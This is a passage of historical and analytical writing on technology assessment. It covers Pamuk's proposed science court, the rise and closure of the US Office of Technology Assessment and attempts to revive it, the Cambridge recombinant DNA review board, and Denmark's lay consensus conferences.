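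In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposes a science court that gives the decision to ordinary citizens. She also described it in an interview with Undark, *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022). Her court would begin with a choice between two policies, such as a strict or a looser lockdown during the Covid-19 pandemic. Scientists would defend each side and question each other before a jury of randomly selected citizens, so that the jurors could see the scientists' evidence and how uncertain their views were. The jury would then recommend one of the two policies. The jurors would "bring their own political beliefs", which Pamuk considers proper because choosing a policy always involves more than science.

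This removes the need to separate facts from values before the hearing, and scientists no longer deliver the verdict. It also makes public the arguments that, according to Pamuk, scientific advisers have usually had in private. Such arguments can let citizens question scientific claims "without accepting or rejecting them wholesale", as Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* puts it, and can help opposition parties offer informed alternatives. Jurors would learn why experts disagree, which Hans Jonas and the atomic scientists had not tried to teach.

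But the jurors would have to judge technical claims without training, and might prefer the more fluent speaker. Kantrowitz's written statements would help them, since a referee could give the jury a list before the hearing of what both sides accept. Pamuk's jury also has less freedom than a Danish lay panel, whose members write their own conclusions. Whoever selects the two policies could leave out a promising one, as the 1925 conference on leaded petrol left out alcohol.

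No government has set up either body. A jury might not have satisfied the Minnesota farmers, who had asked for the governor as their judge. He was an elected politician whom they could try to vote out, and they tried to do so in the 1978 primary. Most members of a randomly selected jury would have used electricity but had no land on the route.

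## The US Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, four years before the White House task force drew up its procedure for a science court. The office opened in 1974 and operated until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Its staff described what a technology was likely to do and what Congress could do about it. The office had no judges and gave no verdicts, and it left the decision to the legislators who had requested the assessment.

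### Daddario's bill

In the early 1960s, members of Congress were voting large sums for research they could not judge. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that committees took their expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". That year the House science committee formed a subcommittee, led by Connecticut Democrat Emilio Daddario, to look for better advice.

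Daddario also worried about side effects. According to *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (Hahn and Chalk, 1972), his subcommittee was the first to use the term "technology assessment", in a report of October 1966. The report's examples of dangers included pesticides, radioactive waste, unemployment and computer data banks that invaded privacy. On 7 March 1967 Daddario introduced a bill for a Technology Assessment Board, mainly to start a discussion. The board would identify the undesirable by-products of applied research and tell the public about them early enough for somebody to act. The Act of 1972 did not keep the duty to inform the public. Under the Act, the office worked for Congress, and its findings "may be made available to the public".

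Daddario's committee asked the national academies of science and engineering for advice, and both reported in July 1969. The engineers carried out three trial assessments. They had feared that such studies would mostly obstruct new technology, but concluded that legislators would find them useful. The National Academy of Sciences' report, *Technology: Processes of Assessment and Choice*, dealt more with principles. Its panel found that people meant different things by assessment. Some wanted to protect the environment, while others hoped to find civilian uses for space and defence technology. The panel recommended assessment bodies close to both the President and Congress, with no power to promote or regulate anything. It also wanted officials to count reversibility as a major benefit of a project and irreversibility as a major drawback, which was close to the advice Collingridge gave eleven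 years later.

Opponents of technology assessment included businessmen, who called it "technology arrestment", and the economist Larry Ruff. Ruff testified at the hearings that assessment was "conceptually impossible" because societies were too complex for any committee to trace a technology's effects, even in retrospect. He preferred to charge polluters a fee. But a government can set a fee only after someone has discovered that a substance is harmful, and for leaded petrol that took decades.

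Daddario denied that he wanted to regulate anything. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, shows how Daddario and his allies came to describe the office less as a warning system and more as a source of information for Congress. They had a good argument, because the President's agencies were asking for a supersonic airliner and an anti-missile system, and most of the experts who testified about such projects worked for those agencies. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House that Congress was often "flying blind".

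### Who would control the office

The bill's supporters changed the membership of the governing board several times.

| Version | Members of Congress | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970 | 4 | The heads of Congress's audit and research agencies, and 7 members of the public |
| July 1970 | 4 | The same two officials, 6 members of the public and the office's director |
| February 1972, before the House debate | 4 | The same two officials, 4 members of the public and the director |
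| February 1972, after the House debate | 10 | None |
| October 1972, as enacted | 12 | The director, without a vote |

The President would have appointed the board's four public members. During the House debate Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, argued that this would give the President a majority. He counted the two officials on the board as the President's people too, since the President appointed the head of the audit agency and the man who chose the head of the research agency. These six could outvote the four legislators and pick the director, "and that gives him 7 to 4". Brooks proposed a board made up only of legislators, and won by 29 votes to 19. The House then passed the bill by 256 to 118, with Republicans almost evenly split.

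Brooks had given the majority party more seats on the board and barred the director from starting studies. The Senate gave each party three seats from each chamber, let the director propose studies in consultation with the board, and moved the outside experts to an advisory council. President Nixon signed the Act on 13 October 1972.

Brooks's amendment kept the President out but also left scientists and the public without a vote, and the council soon found that it had little influence. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, wanted a study of generic drugs because witnesses before his subcommittee had contradicted one another. The council was supposed to comment first but was not due to meet for another month. "It's ridiculous," said one senator, and the board went ahead without the council's comments. The council's chairman, the physicist Harold Brown, resigned in 1975.

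Daddario was the first director. His successor, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of subjects, which was closer to the early warning that Daddario had originally wanted. According to Kunkle, the board disliked this independence, and Peterson left after about a year. John Gibbons, a physicist who ran the office from 1979 to 1993, went back to serving the committees and surveyed them each year about their needs.

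### From request to report

A committee chairman, the board, or the director after consulting the board could request a full assessment. Chairmen could also do so on behalf of the senior member of the minority party. In practice, the staff often suggested a subject to a committee, which then formally requested it, so the office had more influence over its programme than the rules implied.

Peter Blair, then an assistant director, described in a 1994 talk how the office carried out a study. The staff first agreed the scope with the committee and asked the board to approve it. A small team did part of the research and hired contractors for the rest. The Act forbade the office to run laboratories, so, unlike the proposed Atomic Development Authority, it depended on other people's experiments.

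Each study had an advisory panel, usually of 12 to 20 people, including experts and representatives of industry, labour and consumers. Panel members criticised the work but did not have to agree with it or with one another. Blair said that if a consensus had been possible, Congress would probably not have asked for the study. Up to a hundred outsiders then reviewed the draft. Finally, the board decided whether to release the report, judging only whether the staff had consulted widely and followed the procedure. One board member voted to release a study of the textile industry, then attacked some of its policy options in a press release the next day. Blair thought this was proper, because a member could approve the process without liking the result.

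The office's reports seldom recommended anything. They set out several policies and the likely consequences of each. This suited both the board, on which neither party had a majority, and legislators who wanted to make up their own minds. Harold Green had wanted a different kind of agency, one that would argue only against new technologies.

A typical assessment took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000, excluding overheads. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports that the annual budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. It also reports that Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 from 1985, and that temporary staff and contractors brought the total to about 200 in the early 1990s. The office produced about 750 documents, including full assessments, background papers, case studies and records of workshops.

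### A paper on missile defence

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for research into a defence that would remove the threat of nuclear missiles. Many of the proposed weapons were lasers and other beam weapons based in space. That spring the office expected Congress to ask about them, so it hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had previously worked for the office, to write a background paper. He was about half finished in November when two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, asked for the paper before their hearings in April.

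Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, acknowledged that more was unknown than could be described in detail, because every scheme existed only on paper. This was the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. Carter therefore looked for features that any version of the technology would share.

One of these was the time available to hit Soviet missiles. The beams were supposed to strike in the "boost phase", while the missiles' engines were burning, because a burning rocket is easy to see and a single hit can destroy all its warheads before they separate. The Soviet SS-18 burned for about five minutes and finished at an altitude of 300 to 400 kilometres, whereas the American MX burned for three minutes and finished at 200. Studies for the Defense Department had shown that a missile the size of the MX, with a quarter less payload, could finish in under a minute at 80 to 90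 kilometres. Some kinds of beam cannot reach that far down into the atmosphere. The Soviet Union could therefore counter an elaborate system in space by building rockets that burned out faster, and better lasers would not restore the lost time.

Carter concluded that the chance of a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too slim to be "the basis of public expectation or national policy". He separately judged a weaker defence that some experts thought useful. Gibbons read long passages of the paper to the senators on 25 April 1984.

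The most detailed account of the reaction is a hostile one, *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, which Warner (1984) wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. He pointed out that the board had never reviewed the paper, because its rules required approval only for full assessments. The paper cost $29,700, $300 below the limit on what the director could spend without asking. Warner also accused Carter of revealing secrets. An Army official had told Carter that the draft contained sensitive material, but Carter had not asked the responsible offices to clear it. Carter maintained that he could give an adequate picture of the subject without secrets, and Kunkle reports that the charges "did not hold up".

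In June the Defense Department asked the office to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors". Gibbons sent the paper and the department's criticisms to three reviewers: Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; William Perry, a former under-secretary of defence; and Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general. All three praised the paper, and Gibbons refused to withdraw it. Warner objected that none of them sympathised with missile defence. He did not mention that Carter's acknowledgements thank Kent for help with the research. Gibbons should have chosen a reviewer with no connection to the paper instead of Kent, although Kent's help does not make the physics wrong.

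Even Warner concluded that the office performed "an important function" and that its quality controls seemed as careful as those of Congress's other research agencies. He did not want to close the office, but he wanted its board to approve every publication. The office had earned this respect through the slow procedure that Carter's paper had partly bypassed. The board had ordered a full assessment of missile defence in March 1984, but it was not due until the summer of 1985, more than a year after the senators' hearing. On this subject, the office could not give Congress a paper that was both timely and protected by the board.

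The full assessment did not end the dispute. Its advisory panel included Carter and a director from Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, but Warner counted about four critics of missile defence on it for every sympathiser. A more even panel might not have changed the findings, but it would have made them harder to dismiss. The Office of Technology Assessment published another report on the programme, *SDI*, in 1988, and that year Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted". The government ended the programme in 1993 without having deployed a beam weapon in space.

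### Tribe's criticism

Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, had been executive director of the Academy's 1969 panel. In *Technology Assessment and the Fourth Discontinuity* (1973), he criticised the way analysts usually take what people want as given and ask which technology will provide it at the lowest cost. He argued that living with a technology changes what people want, so a society that adopts one is also partly choosing what its members will later value. Their present wishes cannot settle that choice.

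A hypothetical town in 1920 is deciding whether to rebuild for cars. Its residents like walking to the shops and do not mind small houses, so an assessor who uses their preferences reports a loss. Forty years later, the residents love their large gardens and would hate to stop driving, so an assessor who does the same calculation reports a gain. Neither assessor has made a mistake, and the calculation cannot show whose preferences should count.

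Daddario had given grounds for this criticism. In 1967 he wrote that changes in values were slow and hard to predict, so "present human values" would be the standard of measurement. This left out the changes in belief that William Ogburn had put at the end of his chain of effects.

The office's practice was better than his rule. It listed options instead of calculating the best one, so members of Congress could apply their own ideas of a good society. Some reports, including one on infertility in 1988, discussed ethics directly. But committees mostly asked how to solve problems they already had, and in doing so they usually took the goal for granted. Richard Sclove, an American advocate of citizen participation, later complained that the office dealt with ethics inconsistently, rarely traced how one technology sets off a series of social changes, and left out the views of ordinary citizens.

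Carter's paper was the kind of analysis that Tribe described. It accepted the President's goal of defence and tested the means of achieving it. It discussed the effects on strategy and arms control but did not assess them in detail. Tribe's criticism does little to weaken the paper, however, because how long a Soviet rocket burns does not depend on American values. The criticism matters far more for technologies that alter daily life or the human body, which also worried Hans Jonas.

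Tribe was right about the assumption, but what the office should have done instead is less clear. Nobody knows what people will want in fifty years, and an agency with a bipartisan board could hardly tell Congress what kind of people Americans ought to become. The office could have described which habits each option would encourage and how easily people could later reverse the choice. Sweden's Secretariat for Futures Studies did something similar when it compared solar and nuclear power.

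### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, proposed to abolish the office. He said it had "done a good job" but that other agencies did the same work. Another Republican, Amo Houghton, tried to save part of it by cutting its budget from $22 million to $15 million and moving it into the Congressional Research Service. The House agreed, but the Senate's appropriations committee objected that the merger would harm the research service, and the final law provided only for an orderly closure. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act that created the office.

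The wish to cut spending explains the timing. Abolishing the office saved little beside a federal budget of about $1.5 trillion, but the new majority wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own costs first. It also dismissed about a third of the House's committee staff. The wish to cut spending does not explain why Congress abolished the office instead of accepting Houghton's offer to save a third of the money and keep most of the analysts.

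Some Republicans did distrust the office. A 1980 book by the journalist Donald Lambro claimed that its studies always agreed with Senator Kennedy, and the missile-defence dispute gave conservatives a better example. But Packard praised the staff, and Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative, spoke in favour of Houghton's plan. The clearest statement that Republicans opposed the office because they thought it biased comes from a 2004 article in The New Atlantis, but it explains why they did not revive the office. In 1995 distrust probably made the decision easier without being the main cause.

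Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee when the office closed, wrote in 2001 that its reports too often came "well after the decisions had been made". Many supporters of the office agreed. Yet Congress saw the National Academies as one of the replacements. Their studies also took 18 months on average, after six to nine months of arranging a contract, so members who cared mainly about speed would not have chosen them.

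Because the office was slow, few members relied on it. Most of the 535 members of Congress could not request a full assessment. The office's main clients were committee chairmen, and the Democrats among them lost their chairs in January 1995. The new House leaders did not appoint members to the office's board. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, answered questions from every member. The service is an interested party, since it might have taken over the office's work, but its report also quotes people who thought it unsuited to the job.

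The most convincing explanation for the closure is that the office lacked defenders, a weakness that goes back to its 1972 design. Brooks had wanted Congress to have complete control, so the office had no strong supporters elsewhere. Kunkle, writing before the office's fate was decided, added that it had avoided controversy and answered requests so faithfully that its work now looked like that of other agencies. A more independent office would have been easier to distinguish from them, but Peterson's experience suggests that Congress would have closed it sooner. By then, several European parliaments had set up similar offices.

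### The Government Accountability Office and the attempts at revival

Congress turned to the National Academies more often for a while. It requested 59 reports from them in 1997 and 1998, compared with about 22 in a normal two-year Congress, but by 2002 the number had fallen back.

The more lasting replacement was the audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office. In 2001 Congress let it spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. Its staff chose to assess how fingerprints, faces and other bodily features could be used to identify people at the border. They consulted 35 outside experts and reported in November 2002. From then until April 2020 the agency published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year, whereas the old office had completed 15 to 20 a year in the 1980s. In 2019, at Congress's request, it created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team,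 with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140.

Mosher had argued against this arrangement in 1972 because auditors examine a decision "after the water is over the dam". Later critics also doubted that people trained to investigate waste would be good at looking ahead or at discussing values. But the team's parent agency is much harder to abolish than the old office was, because Congress will always need auditors.

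In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments on management, recommended strengthening the existing agencies and adding a small science adviser's office. It did not consider reopening the Office of Technology Assessment, because Congress had declined to for more than two decades. It also found that congressional committees had lost 38 per cent of their staff between 1981 and 2015. More assessments from a new office would not help much if nobody on a committee had time to read them.

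Members have nevertheless tried to revive the office since 2001, when Rush Holt, a physicist in the House, introduced a bill with 87 co-sponsors. In 2016 the House voted 223 to 179 against a proposal by Mark Takano, a California Democrat, to restart it with $2.5 million. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. Takano and Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, also introduced bills that year that dealt with some of the old complaints. The bills would have let any member ask for a study. They would also have required the office to publish its finished work in most cases, which would have restored part of the duty to the public in Daddario's first bill.

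Takano tried again on 29 October 2026, with three other Democrats and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future", he said in the press release *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, 2026), using the same image as Mosher 54 years earlier. The sponsors named artificial intelligence, fusion energy and biotechnology as reasons for acting now. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the new Congressional Office of Technology would have to answer questions within two weeks. It could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and industry for up to a year, and would coordinate with the audit and research agencies to avoid duplicating their work.

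The two-week limit answers the complaint about slowness, but a study like the full missile-defence assessment takes longer than that. An office that spent most of its effort on quick answers would also look much like the Congressional Research Service, which would again invite complaints about duplication. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new office will last only if members want to use it and bring their questions early.

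The bill specifies no funding. The most recent request was for $6 million, less than a fifth of the old office's last full budget, adjusted for inflation. When Will reported on the bill on 2 November, Congress had about two months left to pass it.

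## Lay panels: Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Denmark

A lay panel is a group of people without special expertise who question experts and write their own conclusions. It can show what ordinary citizens think once they have studied a subject, which the Office of Technology Assessment had no way to find out. Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed one in August 1976, while the White House task force was still planning its science court. Denmark began holding them regularly in 1987.

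### A laboratory in a crowded city

The Cambridge dispute concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They often insert it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In 1974 many biologists agreed to postpone some experiments in case they created something dangerous, and in 1975 participants at a meeting at Asilomar, California, worked out precautions for continuing the research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, issued guidelines in June 1976. These ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained organisms, and called for weakened bacteria in some experiments.

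Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory inside an existing building. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) reports that the university announced a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified advertisements without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came. Several of Harvard's own biologists opposed the plan, some of them allied with Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of protests against the Vietnam War. In June the *Boston Phoenix* put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and the story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over its central lawns for parking.

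Mayor Vellucci held two public hearings. At one, transcribed in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. He also asked why anyone should do this work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. When he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in Brookline, where the dean lived, the dean admitted that he would sympathise with the mayor. The NIH had treated safety as a question for scientists and the agency that funded them, but Vellucci made it a question of public health, over which Massachusetts cities had broad powers.

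In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on work that required P3 or P4 laboratories, according to a contemporary account, Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months and then another 30 days. The Minnesota farmers never got such a pause for their science court. In Cambridge, the pause kept the universities from going ahead with the work while the panel was sitting and gave them a good reason to cooperate with it.

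### The review board

The council let the city manager, James Sullivan, choose the members. Sullivan (1976) rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the dispute had started among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds. Arthur Kantrowitz hoped to solve the same problem with judges from neighbouring fields of science, but Sullivan chose city residents.

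He named nine people to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, including a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and a physician who specialised in infectious diseases. None of them did biological research, though the physician had expert knowledge of germs. Another member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, had ties to Science for the People, so the board was not entirely neutral. By January it had eight members, and the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, chaired it.

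The City of Cambridge (1976) asked the board whether research at the P3 level might have "any adverse effect on public health within the City". The members could hire consultants, see the laboratory plans and ask for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They met twice a week for about four months and, according to Cambridge Day (2026), ran their meetings like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours.

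The board wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. This put the burden of proof on the scientists who wanted to do the work, whereas in the 1925 dispute over leaded petrol it had fallen on those who warned of harm. No witness could have met the standard if it were taken literally, because biologists could talk only about probabilities. In practice the members accepted a small risk and added precautions to reduce it.

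On 21 December 1976 the members unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The most important was that all P3 experiments use an "EK2" system, based on a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Hayes told a student reporter, Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually* that the members thought the NIH might later allow some P4 experiments in P3 laboratories, and that they wanted another safeguard "at not much trouble to the researcher". They had found the idea in a study from the University of Michigan.

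Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who disagreed with the critics, thought the condition strict enough for P4 work. George Wald, a Harvard biologist, still opposed the research altogether. Both men praised the board, and Wald said it had educated itself and "exercised sober judgement". Because Wald had lost the argument, his praise is fairly strong evidence that laypeople could master a technical dispute, at least when they had months to do it.

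### From recommendations to law

The council turned the recommendations into law on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to write a safety manual, train their staff, test their bacteria for antibiotic resistance and try to monitor whether the organisms survived in workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community member with no connection to the institution. The ordinance banned the most hazardous class of experiments, and a new city committee would review every proposal. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

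Many scientists disliked the result. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the university's provost that the city had forbidden experiments the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Some Harvard biologists had to borrow space at MIT or in New York State until their own laboratory was ready.

Biotechnology companies chose Cambridge even though, unlike the universities, they could have settled elsewhere. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives said that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while neighbouring towns remained unpredictable. The company discovered that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and it negotiated a new one. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting on the laboratory, and the city would not issue a permit.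 After an unhappy period in Boston, the firm moved to Cambridge in 1982.

Scheffler found this reasoning in company records, which makes it more convincing than a later boast by the city. The records also show that Biogen's scientists considered it essential to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules probably helped less than the universities did. The rules did not drive the industry away, and 130 companies now hold permits in Cambridge, where the committee set up in 1977 still exists. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules.

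The board's technical judgement also still appears sound, since nobody has traced a public health crisis to recombinant DNA research. But its members considered only the question they had been given, and wrote that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering lay outside their task. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA in those years, has pointed out that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse.

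### How a consensus conference works

Cambridge appointed its board for one dispute, but Denmark's parliament created a permanent body, the Danish Board of Technology, in 1986. According to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*, the board's two tasks were to give independent advice and to encourage informed debate in homes, workplaces, schools and town councils as well as in parliament. The second task resembled the duty that Congress had dropped from Daddario's bill.

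Their best-known method was the consensus conference, in which a lay panel produces a public report agreed by its members. It was adapted from an American procedure from 1977, in which medical experts met to assess treatments. The Danes replaced the experts with laypeople (Hendriks 2005, *Lay Citizen Deliberations*), hoping to show policy-makers the social setting of a new technology and to start a public discussion.

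*Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove 2010) describes the procedure in detail. The board first chose a subject that was about to come before parliament. It avoided narrow questions, such as whether one chemical is toxic, and very broad ones, such as what a national environmental strategy should contain. It then appointed a steering committee, which might include an academic, an industrial researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public interest group.

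The board recruited the panel by advertising in newspapers or writing to about 2,000 people chosen at random. Between 100 and 200 usually replied, each with a one-page letter about themselves and their reasons for taking part. The board then selected about 15 of them who roughly reflected the Danish population and had no special knowledge of the subject or stake in it. A panel might include an office worker, a refuse collector and a university graduate.

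The members spent two weekends preparing. On the first, a neutral facilitator helped them discuss a background paper and begin writing the questions they wanted answered. The board used these questions to choose the experts, who could include ethicists, social scientists and representatives of interest groups. On the second weekend, the panel read more and revised its questions. Each expert then prepared a short written answer in everyday language.

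The conference itself lasted four days and was open to the public, usually in the parliament building. On the first day each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions. The panel cross-examined the experts on the second day, then spent the rest of that day and all of the third writing its report without them. The report recorded any disagreements that remained. On the last morning the experts could correct factual errors but not comment on the conclusions, and the panel presented the report at a press conference. The whole process took about six months.

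A Danish panel spent much less time hearing each expert than the Cambridge board did, and relied more on the background paper. But its members could choose what to discuss, whereas the Cambridge board, like the jury in Zeynep Pamuk's proposed science court, had to answer the question it was given.

### Two panels on gene technology

The board held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Marris and Joly point out that the technology was still at an early stage and so, in Collingridge's terms, still easy to control. Parliament later decided that the government's first biotechnology research programme would not fund work on genetically modified animals. Sclove credits the panel with influencing that decision.

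Toft (1996), in *Denmark*, shows that parliament had already virtually banned the release of genetically modified organisms in 1986, after a heated public debate. Many members of parliament were therefore cautious before the panel met. The panel may well have tipped the balance in the separate decision not to fund research on animals, but parliament was already leaning that way. In 1991 parliament relaxed its ban in response to a European directive.

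A second panel, in 1992, considered genetically engineered animals. It judged that using the technique to create new pets would be "entirely unacceptable", but that using it to develop a treatment for human cancer was ethical. It deplored the idea of designing animals to endure industrial farming, and worried that patents would encourage people to treat animals purely as objects. An opinion poll that asked whether people were for or against genetic engineering would not have recorded these distinctions. Klüver (1998), who worked for the board and so was praising its own method, maintained in *Consensus conferences and technological animals* that the panel had done "as fine a job as an ethicist could" and had far more political credibility.

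Sclove wrote in a 1995 essay for the Context Institute that the panel's conclusions influenced later legislation, but he did not name a law. He also wrote that the Danish biotechnology company Novo Nordisk reconsidered its research strategy after the panel condemned designing animals for factory farms and endorsed work on incurable diseases.

### Evidence from outside the organisers

Much of the favourable evidence comes from people who ran or promoted lay panels, including Sclove, who started the first American version in 1997. *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) is a more independent source. Joss surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament and commissioned a poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences. He concluded that participation can help established decision-making but does not replace it. In the academic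 case study *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) still found few empirical studies of how such panels make expertise more democratic.

In 2008 the organisers of an American exercise recruited 74 people in six states to discuss using biotechnology, computing and other techniques to enhance human abilities, and measured how their views changed. The participants met in person for two weekends and held nine two-hour sessions online, where they could question experts. According to Sclove's article *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the share who expected the benefits to outweigh the risks fell from 82 to 66 per cent, a net change of about 12 people. All six groups doubted that the government could regulate the technology effectively, and five gave treating disease a higher priority than enhancing healthy people.

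These figures show that deliberation can change minds without turning people against a technology, but not that the new opinions were better informed. The Cambridge board's use of the Michigan study is better evidence of learning, because the board's members found a technical proposal, understood its purpose and adapted it to local conditions.

A panel can also contribute an idea that experts have overlooked. In 2006 a lay panel in Boston discussed programmes that measure industrial chemicals in people's bodies. Its members suggested that companies could use the data to develop safer substitutes. A scientific journal later called the suggestion important and said experts had not made it before, although the panel did not work out how to implement it.

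The conferences' effects on the wider public are harder to isolate. In his 1995 essay, Sclove cited research suggesting that Danes and their politicians were better informed than people elsewhere about subjects the conferences had covered. But parliament also paid for a public information campaign on gene technology from 1987 to 1990, and the board subsidised hundreds of local debates. The campaign or the debates could have taught people more than newspaper reports about 15 panel members did.

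The 2008 exercise cost roughly $500,000, or nearly $7,000 per participant. It met in six states, which made it more expensive than a single panel. A full study by the Office of Technology Assessment cost $700,000 to $1.4 million in 2010 dollars and took much longer than most participatory exercises, which need two to twelve months. This comparison slightly understates the cost of lay panels, because they rely on research that others have already paid for.

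### World Wide Views

In 2009 the Danish board coordinated a much larger exercise, World Wide Views on Global Warming, to tell negotiators what informed citizens wanted from that December's UN climate conference in Copenhagen. On 26 September about 4,000 people in 38 countries met in local groups, including 78 people at the Boston Museum of Science. All the groups received the same information, discussed the same questions and voted on the same answers. About nine in ten participants thought it urgent to reach an agreement in Copenhagen, but the governments failed to agree on a binding treaty.

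The organisers repeated the exercise in June 2015 with about 10,000 people in 76 countries, and the Paris Agreement followed in December. Neither result is good evidence about the citizens' influence, because governments had been negotiating for years and had much stronger reasons for what they did.

To make the votes comparable, the organisers had to give up much of what distinguished a consensus conference. Participants had one day instead of several months, and they could not write their own questions, choose what to ask the experts or draft a long report. The 1992 panel could not have explained in such a vote why it accepted one use of engineered animals and rejected another. World Wide Views was closer to an opinion poll, though more useful than an ordinary one because participants had just read a briefing.

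### What experts leave out

Sclove thought that leaving citizens out of technology assessment violated democratic principle and made the analysis worse. If an assessment body consults industry, unions and environmental groups, its report will probably cover profits, jobs and pollution, because those groups care about them. But nobody has the job of asking how a technology will affect family life, local communities or the distribution of political power.

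These effects often come from several technologies together, or from other people's choices. Someone who would like to cycle to work may drive because other people's cars make cycling dangerous. Online shopping may take money from local businesses and so reduce the number of public places where neighbours meet and discuss common problems. In Sclove's view, experts avoid such subjects partly because they fear that revealing their values would lose them their professional standing, a risk laypeople don't face.

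The 1992 panel's concern about treating animals as objects supports Sclove's argument. But the examples of cycling and online shopping are his own, and he has a doctorate in political science. Experts can evidently study these effects if asked, and 15 lay people meeting over a few weekends are not especially well placed to trace how several technologies interact over decades. Lay panels are better at judging which effects matter. Sclove wanted them to work alongside expert assessment.

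### Small panels, chosen questions and no reply

Fifteen people cannot represent a country statistically. Even if the board had chosen them at random, a view held by one Dane in ten would have been absent from about one panel in five. The choice was not random, since only 5 to 10 per cent of those invited replied. Sclove answered that the panels only gave advice, and that hearing from 15 citizens was better than hearing from none. This is a reasonable defence as long as nobody presents the report as the will of the people. He suggested holding several panels on important subjects, which would also show whether different groups reached the same conclusions.

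Organisers can influence a panel without telling it what to think. The Danish board chose the subject, the members and the experts, and its steering committee approved the background paper. A mixed committee and the panel's right to write its own questions limited this power. These safeguards could not make up for subjects the board never selected or arguments that neither the background paper nor any witness mentioned.

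Denmark also required nobody to respond to a panel's report, whereas the Dutch government must respond to its scientific council. Danish politicians could praise the citizens' work and then ignore the report. Cambridge's panel had more effect because the city council had requested its advice, had the power to act on it and had to make a decision because a moratorium was about to expire. The audience of the atomic scientists' campaign in 1946 did not have to decide anything.

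### After the Danish board lost its grant

The board held more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia, an online collection of public participation cases. In 2011 a newly elected government ended the board's grant to save money, and the public body closed. It had too few defenders, even though it had a duty to promote debate and researchers in at least 16 countries had copied its method. A private non-profit foundation took over the name and the work in 2012.

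The foundation still organises lay panels, but it gets most of its money from commissions and research grants, so each project needs a funder. Bertrand de Jouvenel's free trade in conjectures had the same weakness. The old board, by contrast, could choose a subject that no ministry or company wanted discussed and hold the conference in parliament.

Some governments have since used lay panels for artificial intelligence. In 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing the technology and wrote recommendations for the authorities. Cambridge held a town hall meeting on artificial intelligence in 2025. A town hall meeting lets many more residents speak than a review board does, but it does not give them 75 hours to question the scientists. In Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, the historian Luis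 Campos compares today's arguments about AI with the hearings of 1976.

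## Technology assessment for European parliaments

The Danish Board of Technology was one of several bodies that European countries set up in the 1980s for parliamentary technology assessment, which is done by or for a legislature. Their founders admired the American Office of Technology Assessment but did not copy it.

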